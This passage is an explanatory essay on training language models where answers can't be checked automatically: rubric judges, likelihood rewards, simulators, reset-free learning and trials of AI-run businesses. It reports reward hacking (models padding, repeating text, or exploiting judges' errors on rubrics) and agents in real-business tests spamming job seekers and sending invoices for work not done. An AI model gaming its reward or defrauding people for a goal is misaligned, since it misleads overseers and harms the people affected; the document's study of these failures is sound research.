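The quality of the reward therefore depends heavily on who writes the rubric. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, notes that using one general rubric for all questions encourages reward hacking. It also notes that a model writing a separate rubric for each question from memory can include only what it already knows.

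### Comparing answers

A judge can also compare answers with each other. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the model compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's score is the share of the others that it beats. A memo that beats five of the seven others scores 5/7. This largely avoids groups in which every answer gets the same score and the model learns nothing.

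However, the score only compares the answers with each other. If all eight memos contain the same wrong cost, the best-written one still scores highest. The method also needs many comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so judging 13 criteria separately takes 364 comparisons for a single request.

### The likelihood of a known good answer

If someone has already written a good answer, training can work without a judge. The model writes out its reasoning, and the software calculates how likely the model would be to produce the known answer after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the answer more likely gets a higher reward.

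*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability of the whole answer as the reward, which works well when answers are short. If the model gives each token a probability of 80 percent, the reward is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, for a five-token answer, but 0.8^200, or about 4 × 10^−20, for a 200-token answer. The reward for the longer answer is almost zero however good the reasoning is. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this by averaging the probabilities of the individual tokens. Another solution is to take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Training can then use the difference when each token's probability rises from 80 to 82 percent, because the 200-token answer's score improves from −44.6 to −39.7.

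*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these variants and found that only the logarithm worked in every setting. On mathematics problems it did at least as well as ordinary pass/fail rewards. On long, open-ended answers it only matched supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the known answers, and the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

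There is also more than one good way to write a memo, but likelihood rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals. Rewarding the likelihood of the model's own response, without a known answer, is worse. When *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested this as a bonus, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

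### Hindsight and rebuilt tasks

People can often recognise good work even if they couldn't have specified it beforehand. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) starts from this observation and describes how to turn records of real work into rewards and tasks. He leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models.

A hindsight judgement scores an action using what happened next. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a recorded action, such as taking an apple from a cabinet in a simulated house, once using only what the agent knew at the time and once using the result as well. Over a single step, the result is good evidence of how good the action was. Over a long project, a judge that knows the result may reward luck, for example by rating a candidate's decision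 to skip every debate as good strategy because the candidate won.

The other approach starts from finished work and works backwards to a task. In Brown's simplest example, one model writes a question that a document answers, other models confirm that the document answers it, and the model in training must then find the answer without being given the document. For code, the developer takes a change that a project has already accepted, removes the new code and keeps the tests. The task is known to be possible because somebody has already done it.

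But the records weren't written for this purpose. OpenAI found that the problem description, the accepted code and the tests in them don't always match, partly because contributors settled the details in long discussions. The tests can also be too strict, because contributors wrote them to check one particular solution.

### Three experiments with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and group-relative training used the scores to update the model. In the best version, the judge received the whole rubric and gave each response one overall rating. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, this improved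 scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
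| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over the judge's rating alone. The rubric added another four points. The rubric's weights seem to matter little, since a version without them did slightly better in a separate test. The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also judged the trained models in the main comparison, so a model that had learned to fool it would have scored well too. No people compared the trained models' answers.

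The successor to this method changes the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) started with rubrics written by people. At each step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and turned the differences into new criteria. For example, the original rubric would not penalise a response about testing for carbon dioxide that added an accurate but irrelevant fact. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the responses against the longer rubric. The researchers chose this grader partly for how well it agreed with people's ratings of answers to 1,000 prompts.

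The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of comparisons it won, according to model judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Rubrics extended during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

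Extending the rubrics helped on every measure, but correcting for answer length reduces a gain of 25 points to about two and eliminates the gain from fixed rubrics. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers. After training on expert questions, the model also improved from 34.7 to 38.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where longer answers don't help.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better check by human experts. The researchers used published papers to create research goals, each with a rubric of ten criteria for a good plan. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote eight plans for each goal, and a frozen copy of the model graded them. Only the grader could see the rubric. The researchers penalised plans longer than 750 words to discourage padding.

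Twenty-five machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals from before and after training.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that a rubric can improve open-ended work in ways that experts value. The average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, though, and the plans became more complicated. The experts considered 84 percent of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan. Some of the others may have described what the original researchers happened to do, and a good plan that took a different approach would then lose marks.

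### When the judge's errors become the target

The main objection to all these methods is that a model learns whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. Consistent mistakes matter more than random ones, which mostly cancel out over many attempts. If a judge regularly treats a confident tone as evidence, then among equally good answers the confident ones get positive advantages, and each update makes the model sound more confident. Rezaei and colleagues mention a case from earlier research in which models began calling their own advice the most relevant and the judge accepted the claim.

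*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they used three leading models to check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

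With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The mistakes resemble those in the warehouse example. In 36 percent of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a risk without saying how to reduce it. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unstated. In the rest, the judge accepted something that was related to the criterion but didn't meet it.

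On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. Its training score kept rising, so a developer watching only that score would not have noticed the decline. Gunjal and colleagues had used the same weak judge, which is a reason to treat their results with some caution.

A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three leading models compared answers from before and after the medical training that used this judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could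 go wrong, and 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains the results.

These verdicts come from models, which may share blind spots. Human experts did prefer the model Goel and colleagues trained, but the researchers had limited the length of plans and stopped training early. They used the version from update 100 because, after about 120 updates, their grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet. Rubrics can therefore still be useful, but reward hacking limits how long a developer can train against the same one.

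Several methods try to extend that limit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits random criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Motwani and colleagues start with one criterion and add another every 100 updates, because training on a single criterion stopped improving the stories overall at about that point. Their model kept improving for more than 1,000 updates, while a fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that rubrics that change during training react only to behaviour the model has already shown, so it looks for weaknesses in the rubric beforehand by simulating how a model might exploit them. None of these methods corrects an error that the judge makes on every criterion.

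### Code that passes the tests

Programs can also miss important qualities. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three projects in the benchmark and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

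The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for this. For example, a model with a 34 percent approval rate would be adjusted to 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

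METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. Still, a model trained only on these tests gets no reward for clear code, so even checkable work is partly open-ended. Rubrics may help with that part. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

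### Is judging easier than producing?

The usual reply to worries about judges is that judging work is easier than producing it. Many readers can recognise a good short story but couldn't write one. If the same is true of a model, it can use its own judgement to improve its writing.

Motwani and colleagues turned this into a test. A model writes N answers to the same request and picks the best. If its picks are better on average than its single answers, there is a gap between its ability to judge and its ability to produce:

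gap = average quality of the answer it picks − average quality of one answer

They tested two models on short stories and used GPT-5.2 to measure quality. Choosing between even two stories helped. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and was larger for the model with 8 billion weights than for the one with 4 billion.

They then trained the smaller model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge and no human preferences. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that a model can learn from its own judgement, at least in fiction.

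The test is easy to pass, though, because a judge that picks the better of two stories 51 percent of the time will normally show a gap. A judge used for training must also remain reliable on the unusual answers that training encourages. Goel and colleagues' grader became unreliable, rating the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less efficient.

Judging is also easier when the judge has more information than the model it grades. Goel and colleagues' grader had a rubric from a finished paper, and the model writing the plan didn't. No such paper exists for a question that is still open. In other cases, quality can be judged only later, as in Wei's example of a bison and broccoli diet. A model that judges itself can't supply knowledge it lacks. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on its own judgments can only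 sharpen what it already covers.

### A score is not a second attempt

The experiments with rubrics worked partly because a model can attempt the same writing task many times. Gunjal and colleagues' model answered each question 16 times, and Goel and colleagues' model wrote eight plans for each of several thousand goals. No attempt changed the starting point for the next, so the researchers only had to supply a judge.

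But the judge scored the plan, not the results of following it. Goel and colleagues' experts predicted which plans would lead to better results, and nobody carried the plans out. A judge could likewise use a rubric to compare eight plans for a new business, but not eight versions of the business's first year, because only one will happen. Even a perfect judge could give that year only one score, with no other scores to average and compare it with.

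A critic could use a single result, but only after thousands of scored attempts at similar work. Hindsight judgements are also limited, because they add information about what happened but don't show what would have happened otherwise. Rebuilt tasks can be repeated if the record contains everything needed to start again. A code repository often does, but the record of an election campaign doesn't, because it can't include the voters.

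*What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, points out that harder problems leave less scope for parallel or repeated attempts. Rubrics and judges can therefore extend training to a great deal of writing, analysis and planning. They can also score work that happens only once, but they can't supply the repeated attempts that training needs.

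## Tasks that can only be attempted in the real world

Patel's examples of work that a developer can't replay are building a business, winning an election, arguing a court case and trading. Anyone who tries one of these again faces a different world, partly because people have reacted to the earlier attempt. A shop that cuts its prices may gain customers until its competitors cut theirs. A lawyer who wins with an unusual argument will find the next opponent ready for it. A trader who buys on a pattern in share prices pushes the prices up, which weakens the pattern.

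All four tasks contain smaller parts that happen many times, and these are much easier to practise.

| Task | What happens once | What happens many times |
|---|---|---|
| Building a business | The company's growth | Adverts, sales calls, price tests |
| Winning an election | The campaign | Conversations with voters, appeals for money |
| Arguing a case | The trial | Legal research, drafting, rehearsed questioning |
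| Trading | Each day's market | Individual trades |

According to Interconnects, developers probably already train agents for long tasks in this way. OpenAI trained Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, on tasks that required a browser and Python. The newsletter's interpretation is that this training made the individual steps more reliable, and that prompting and longer running times accounted for the rest of the agent's ability to do long tasks. But a model running a company can do every step well and still sell a product that nobody wants. The choice of product is a single decision, and it can be judged only by the company's results.

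### A thousand short attempts and a thousand long ones

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 attempts at a task. The time they take depends on how many can run at once.

| | Ten-minute attempts | Two-year attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10 minutes | 2 years |
| Eight rounds of 125 | 80 minutes | 16 years |
| One after another | 7 days | 2,000 years |

The middle row is closest to how training works. Group-relative training is normally on-policy, meaning it uses attempts made by the current model, so the developer has to finish one round before the improved model can start the next. Training can tolerate slightly outdated attempts, but a two-year-old attempt would come from a model several generations back. A run of 65,000 attempts in rounds of 128 would take three and a half days if each attempt took ten minutes, and about 1,000 years if each took two years, however many investors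 or clients the developer could find.

Early results can shorten the wait, since a founder doesn't need two years to notice that nobody is buying, but they can also mislead. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* described a Stockholm café two weeks after Andon Labs, which tests AI in real and simulated businesses, put an AI agent in charge. Two weeks of good sales don't show whether customers will return once the novelty wears off, or whether the café can pay its rent for a year.

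### Learning without a reset

Robotics researchers faced this problem long before anyone trained language models as agents, because a robot that knocks over a cup has to pick it up before it can practise again. In reset-free learning, the learner is given a starting state only once, and each later attempt begins where the last one ended.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts learning with and without resets on one scale, the probability ε that the environment resets after each step. The learner works for an average of 1/ε steps between resets. Ordinary experiments reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. A robot that somebody visits every few hours or days might get a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, while a company never gets one, so its ε is zero.

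They also distinguish two goals. A learner might practise without resets and then face a test from the usual starting state, in which case mistakes during practice cost nothing. Or it might have to do well throughout, with its score the average reward over its whole life:

average reward = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_h) / h, as h grows

A business has the second goal, because money it loses while learning is gone.

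Sharma and colleagues tested several methods on simulated robots. The table shows their final success rates on three tasks, where 1.00 is perfect. All the methods except the last got a reset only every few hundred thousand steps.

| Method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between doing the task and undoing it | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
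| Alternate between doing the task and seeking new states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Practise from a planned series of starting points | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary learning with frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary methods depend heavily on resets, as *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found. The method in the second row uses an idea from *Leave no Trace* (2017), in which the robot also learns to put things back so that it can practise the original skill again. This works well for the door but fails for the peg, which tends to get stuck around the hole, far from where the robot would need to practise. Some states are also irreversible, such as when a robot arm pushes an object out of its reach or a company goes bankrupt.

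Learning without resets can make a policy better at handling varied starting positions. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 percent of its performance, while two trained without resets lost 2 and 14.3 percent. The reset-free policies had already dealt with a wider range of situations during training. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that an environment that changes by itself can make learning without resets easier. A shop is similar, since new customers arrive each morning whatever went wrong the day before.

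In those robot experiments the rules of the world stayed the same. In a non-stationary environment the rules change, so an action that worked last year may fail now. The standard remedy is to give recent results more weight. The learner keeps an estimate Q of how well an action works and updates it after each result r:

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

With α = 0.1, a result loses half its weight after about seven more results. Seven results may take a minute for an online advert, but they take 14 years for two-year lawsuits in sequence, during which judges retire and the law changes. Raising α discounts old results faster, but the estimate then depends on one or two cases and mostly reflects luck.

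### Reed's case for learning through deployment

These obstacles matter for forecasts of AI progress. Many people expect that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly become better than people at everything else, mostly inside data centres. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this can't happen. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

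He starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. He thinks that if skills carried over widely, laboratories would have shown it by now, and nobody would need to fix failures one at a time.

The material a model would need to practise most jobs doesn't exist. Programmers left their work on the internet, but for most other jobs the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching the present level would take tens of billions of hours of human work. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because it only increases how much a model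 learns from each example, and here there are no examples to learn from.

Reed thinks simulation can't supply the necessary data either. A model confined to a data centre has no reliable way to tell whether it is improving at a job it has never done. METR's study of project maintainers found that even in coding, passing a test doesn't mean that people will accept the work. Reed's deeper objection draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. Customers' preferences for a new product emerge when they choose whether to buy it, so they can't be copied from an existing database. The data therefore has to come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

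Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he admits that parts of the argument are guesses.

### Forethought's reply

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, responds to this kind of argument. It agrees that models generalise poorly and will need real data to learn most jobs, but argues that the learning method can generalise even if the trained model doesn't. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same algorithm, AlphaZero, can master both games. The Transformer, the design behind language models, was first used for text and later worked for images and sound. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

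On this view, AIs doing research in a data centre would first develop a method that learns as efficiently as a person. Gathering data would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, the method could learn from over 300 years of experience in that job. Companies might refuse to share such data, but an AI developer could offer each company a model that works only for that company. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of an intelligence explosion. It concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the earlier step of automating AI research.

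The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, in that both expect models to learn from real work and differ over how much of it a model needs. Reed is right that efficiency is useless without data, which is the situation before deployment. After its first week in a shop, a model has some data, and efficiency then matters a great deal.

Forethought's estimate is plausible for jobs with quick results, such as accounting or customer service, but much less so for the tasks in this section. A thousand four-month recordings don't contain a single complete two-year lawsuit. Recordings of lawyers at different stages would cover every stage, but they wouldn't connect an early decision with the verdict in the same case. Old case files could supply some of those connections, although records alone often can't establish whether a decision helped.

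The examples of transfer are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a general learning method can still be very inefficient. AlphaZero could learn a new game, but it needed an enormous amount of practice at that game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, which would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day. The human brain is the only example on the list that learns difficult jobs from a few years of experience, and nobody yet knows how to reproduce that ability.

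Reed's point about markets is sound, but it doesn't rule out useful practice in a simulator. Human founders don't know what customers will want either. A simulator that weeded out hopeless products would save a company money even if it couldn't identify the best one.

### Practice in an imagined world

Patel is more hopeful about simulation than Reed, though he calls the idea speculative. He imagines a model that builds its own simulation of the work it has seen, practises there, and uses the results to change its weights, which he calls dreaming. A user might end a session with a command that makes the model use a large amount of computing to practise that user's job. The model would then learn much more from a little real experience.

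His precedent is EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built to learn Atari games from two hours of play. It learns a model of the game that predicts the next state and the coming points from the current state and a possible move. Before each real move, it searches through many imagined continuations. It then trains itself to choose the moves the search favoured. It also returns to recorded play with its improved model, so it can learn from the same two hours repeatedly.

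EfficientZero and a human tester each had two hours of practice. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human scores 100, EfficientZero averaged 194 across 26 games, with a median of 109, and beat the human in 14 of them. An earlier system needed 500 times as much play to reach a similar level. The average somewhat overstates EfficientZero's overall performance because Breakout, where it scored 414 points against the human's 30, contributes 55 of the 194. In Private Eye, it scored 97 against the human's 69,571.

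As Patel says, whether this makes EfficientZero more sample-efficient than a person depends on whether imagined play counts as experience. For real-world tasks it shouldn't, because computing power is much easier to get than years of business experience. But EfficientZero's performance depends heavily on the quality of the imagined game. When Ye and colleagues removed the part of the training that keeps predicted states close to the real ones, the median score fell from 109 to 34.

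Atari games are also among the easiest environments for a learned model to simulate, because the rules never change, points arrive quickly, and a new game starts whenever the old one ends. EfficientZero shows that a learned simulator can greatly reduce the real experience a learner needs, but it didn't test learning without resets or among competitors who respond to the learner.

### What a simulator has to get right

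Language models can already simulate some software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates seven kinds of environment by predicting what each would return, given its current state and an agent's action. The researchers could also introduce difficulties on purpose, and agents that practised on these did better than agents trained only in real environments. A simulator can therefore be better than a real environment for training agents to handle problems that rarely occur in practice.

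According to *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), a good simulator should be fast, faithful, general and steerable. Faithfulness is the hardest to establish. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that an agent in an invented environment may train on wrong rewards. It tests simulators by comparing their predictions with what real software does, but good results there don't guarantee accuracy where the rules are unwritten or there is no real version to compare against. Developers can therefore check a simulator most easily when it simulates software, which they could often copy instead.

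A simulator needn't be right about everything, but it has to rank strategies in roughly the right order. Suppose a model tries 1,000 strategies in simulation and adopts the one that scores best. If the strategies' real values follow a bell curve, a perfect simulator would on average lead it to one 3.24 standard deviations better than the average strategy. With an imperfect simulator, the expected real gain is

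gain = 3.24 / √(1 + q²)

where q is the typical size of the simulator's errors divided by the typical real difference between strategies. If the errors are as large as the differences, the gain is still 2.3. If they are three times as large it falls to 1.0, while the simulator promises 10.2. Even a poor simulator can therefore be useful, provided that nobody believes its numbers.

The formula assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that simulated customers never complain about spam. The best-scoring strategies would be those that sent the most spam, and the more the model practised, the worse it would do with real customers. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which agents learn strategies that work only in the simulation. It adds that simulations tend to be simpler than real tasks and to offer too few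 situations.

A developer can simulate trading by replaying past prices as often as she likes. But the model's orders don't affect those prices, and a language model may have learned from its pretraining data what happened next. Choosing a strategy by its past results is also risky. If 1,000 strategies are all worthless, the best will still look 3.24 standard deviations better than average on past data. Forecasting public events is easier to practise, because a forecast rarely changes the event and a model can make thousands at once, but the answers to new questions still take weeks or years to arrive.

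One remedy is to test the simulator's highest-rated proposals in the real world. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this for AI research. A language model uses records of real experiments to predict how proposed ones will turn out. The researchers then run a few of the proposals it rates highest and add the results to the records, which corrects the simulator where its mistakes do most harm. This suits experiments that take hours, but a founder can't launch the five highest-rated companies from each round of practice and wait to see which survive.

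### Persuasion without years of practice

Persuasion seems to be a counterexample to Reed's first premise, that skill needs practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants had a typed conversation, usually about ten minutes long, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

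Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. In a related study, canvassers from the same firm had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers gave the model no such practice. They only instructed it to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that earlier research had found effective.

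So a model can beat experienced professionals at a task with real consequences without any known training on that task. This is evidence for the laboratories' view that broad training produces useful skills on other tasks. Reed makes an exception for work that consists of text, which limits how much this result counts against him. Anthropic's training may also have included a lot of persuasive writing, and people's preferences between answers could reward persuasiveness without anyone intending it.

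The model's advantage may also come more from speed than from insight. In the experiments on political opinions, AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

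The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would have to decide whom to talk to, when, and about what, and it would have to reach voters who are not paid to listen.

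Fundraising conversations would also be fairly easy to train on directly. Each takes ten minutes, its result is the amount donated, and thousands can run at once with different people. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment included 1,528 conversations with the model alone. A developer could use the donations as rewards to improve this part of a campaign without replaying an election.

### Simulated and real businesses

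Running a business combines many such parts, and models do it much better in simulation than in reality. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and refunds. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the result is good evidence that a model can pursue a goal through a long series of decisions.

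In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real customers. Three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the models had bank accounts, web hosting and advertising, but could not contact strangers uninvited and had to deliver within 24 hours something that a customer couldn't simply get from a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

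| Model | Sales | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

The comparison with the vending machine is unfair because a simulated year is much longer than 77 hours, and few human founders make a profit in their first three days. The vending machine also came with a location and passing customers, whereas the real businesses required thinking of a product and finding buyers, which Reed would expect a simulator to miss.

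Astra came first because it spent little, although it sold nothing, and a model that did nothing would have beaten it. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs says Astra's choice was based more on pessimism than on data. If losses count while a learner is still learning, it has a good reason to avoid experiments, but it needs them to find out what sells.

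Even a model that experiments would learn slowly at this scale. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with a typical 4 percent for businesses run by people. At that rate, eleven sales would take roughly 650 clicks. To reliably detect an increase from 1.7 to 2.0 percent after changing a page, the model would need about 32,000 clicks on each version of the page. A large shop gets that many in a day, but a new business may never get them.

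Mistakes in real businesses also harm people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers cancelled them. If revenue had been the reward in a training run, a single paid invoice would have reinforced the fraud.

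An earlier Bottleneck Labs test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, closely fits Reed's claim about practice. The model took over an existing phone app for 24 hours. It made several good changes to the code, the kind of work models practise most, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

Longer trials are under way at Andon Labs, which went from one vending machine to AI-run shops and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In *Vending-Bench*, its co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning the records of these businesses into repeatable tests. Such a test can put a model in a situation that a real manager faced, but the records don't include how customers would have reacted to a different decision.

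One of the shops has already had a more basic problem with its AI manager's memory. The manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written the relevant policy but had forgotten it and needed a reminder. More months in the shop would have been of little use to Luna while it couldn't remember its own rules.

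## Learning within a session, from context and notes

Luna had its rule about lateness in writing, but the text wasn't in the model's context when it was needed. If developers can solve that problem, models may not have to change their weights after release. Patel's June 2026 essay sets out this view before rejecting it. On this view, the finished model needs to learn quickly within a session, and reinforcement learning has been improving that. The session would also have to hold the six months or so of experience that a new employee needs to become useful.

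Six months of work may involve less text than people expect. If a new employee hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, the rate Patel assumes for people, that comes to about 2 million words, or nearly 3 million tokens, in six months (1,040 working hours). Several models already accept 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But an agent's records are much larger. Ten coding tasks a day at 131,000 tokens each come to 170 million tokens in six months, and video of the same working hours would take about a billion.

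### How a model learns from its context

Suppose a user gives a model three product descriptions with a shop's internal codes, then a fourth description without a code. The model can often work out the coding system and supply the missing code. This is called in-context learning, which OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020.

In-context learning depends on attention, the part of the network that connects each token with earlier ones. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key used for matching and a value that holds the information to pass on. At a later token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with all the earlier keys. It then mixes the earlier values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. In the shop example, this lets the model draw on the three known codes when it writes the fourth.

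Earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache affects the output much as extra weights would, but it lasts only for the session.

### What the memory costs

Patel compares the size of this cache with the size of the weights, using Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. He gives only the results, but the arithmetic is short. The model has 80 layers. For every token, each layer stores eight keys and eight values, and each of these consists of 128 two-byte numbers:

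80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is 320 KB, or 2.6 million bits, per token of context. In training, the model's 70 billion weights of 16 bits each had to absorb 15 trillion tokens:

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The first figure is about 35 million times the second.

A context of a million tokens would need 328 GB of memory, more than twice the 140 GB that the weights take up, and the coding agent's 170 million tokens would need 56 terabytes. One set of weights can serve many users at once, but each session needs its own cache. Long contexts also take more computing, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Newer designs reduce these demands by attending to only some of the earlier tokens or by compressing the cache. Patel still thinks a cache that keeps growing as the model learns can't be the long-term answer,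 and *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) likewise proposes storing reusable knowledge in additional weights.

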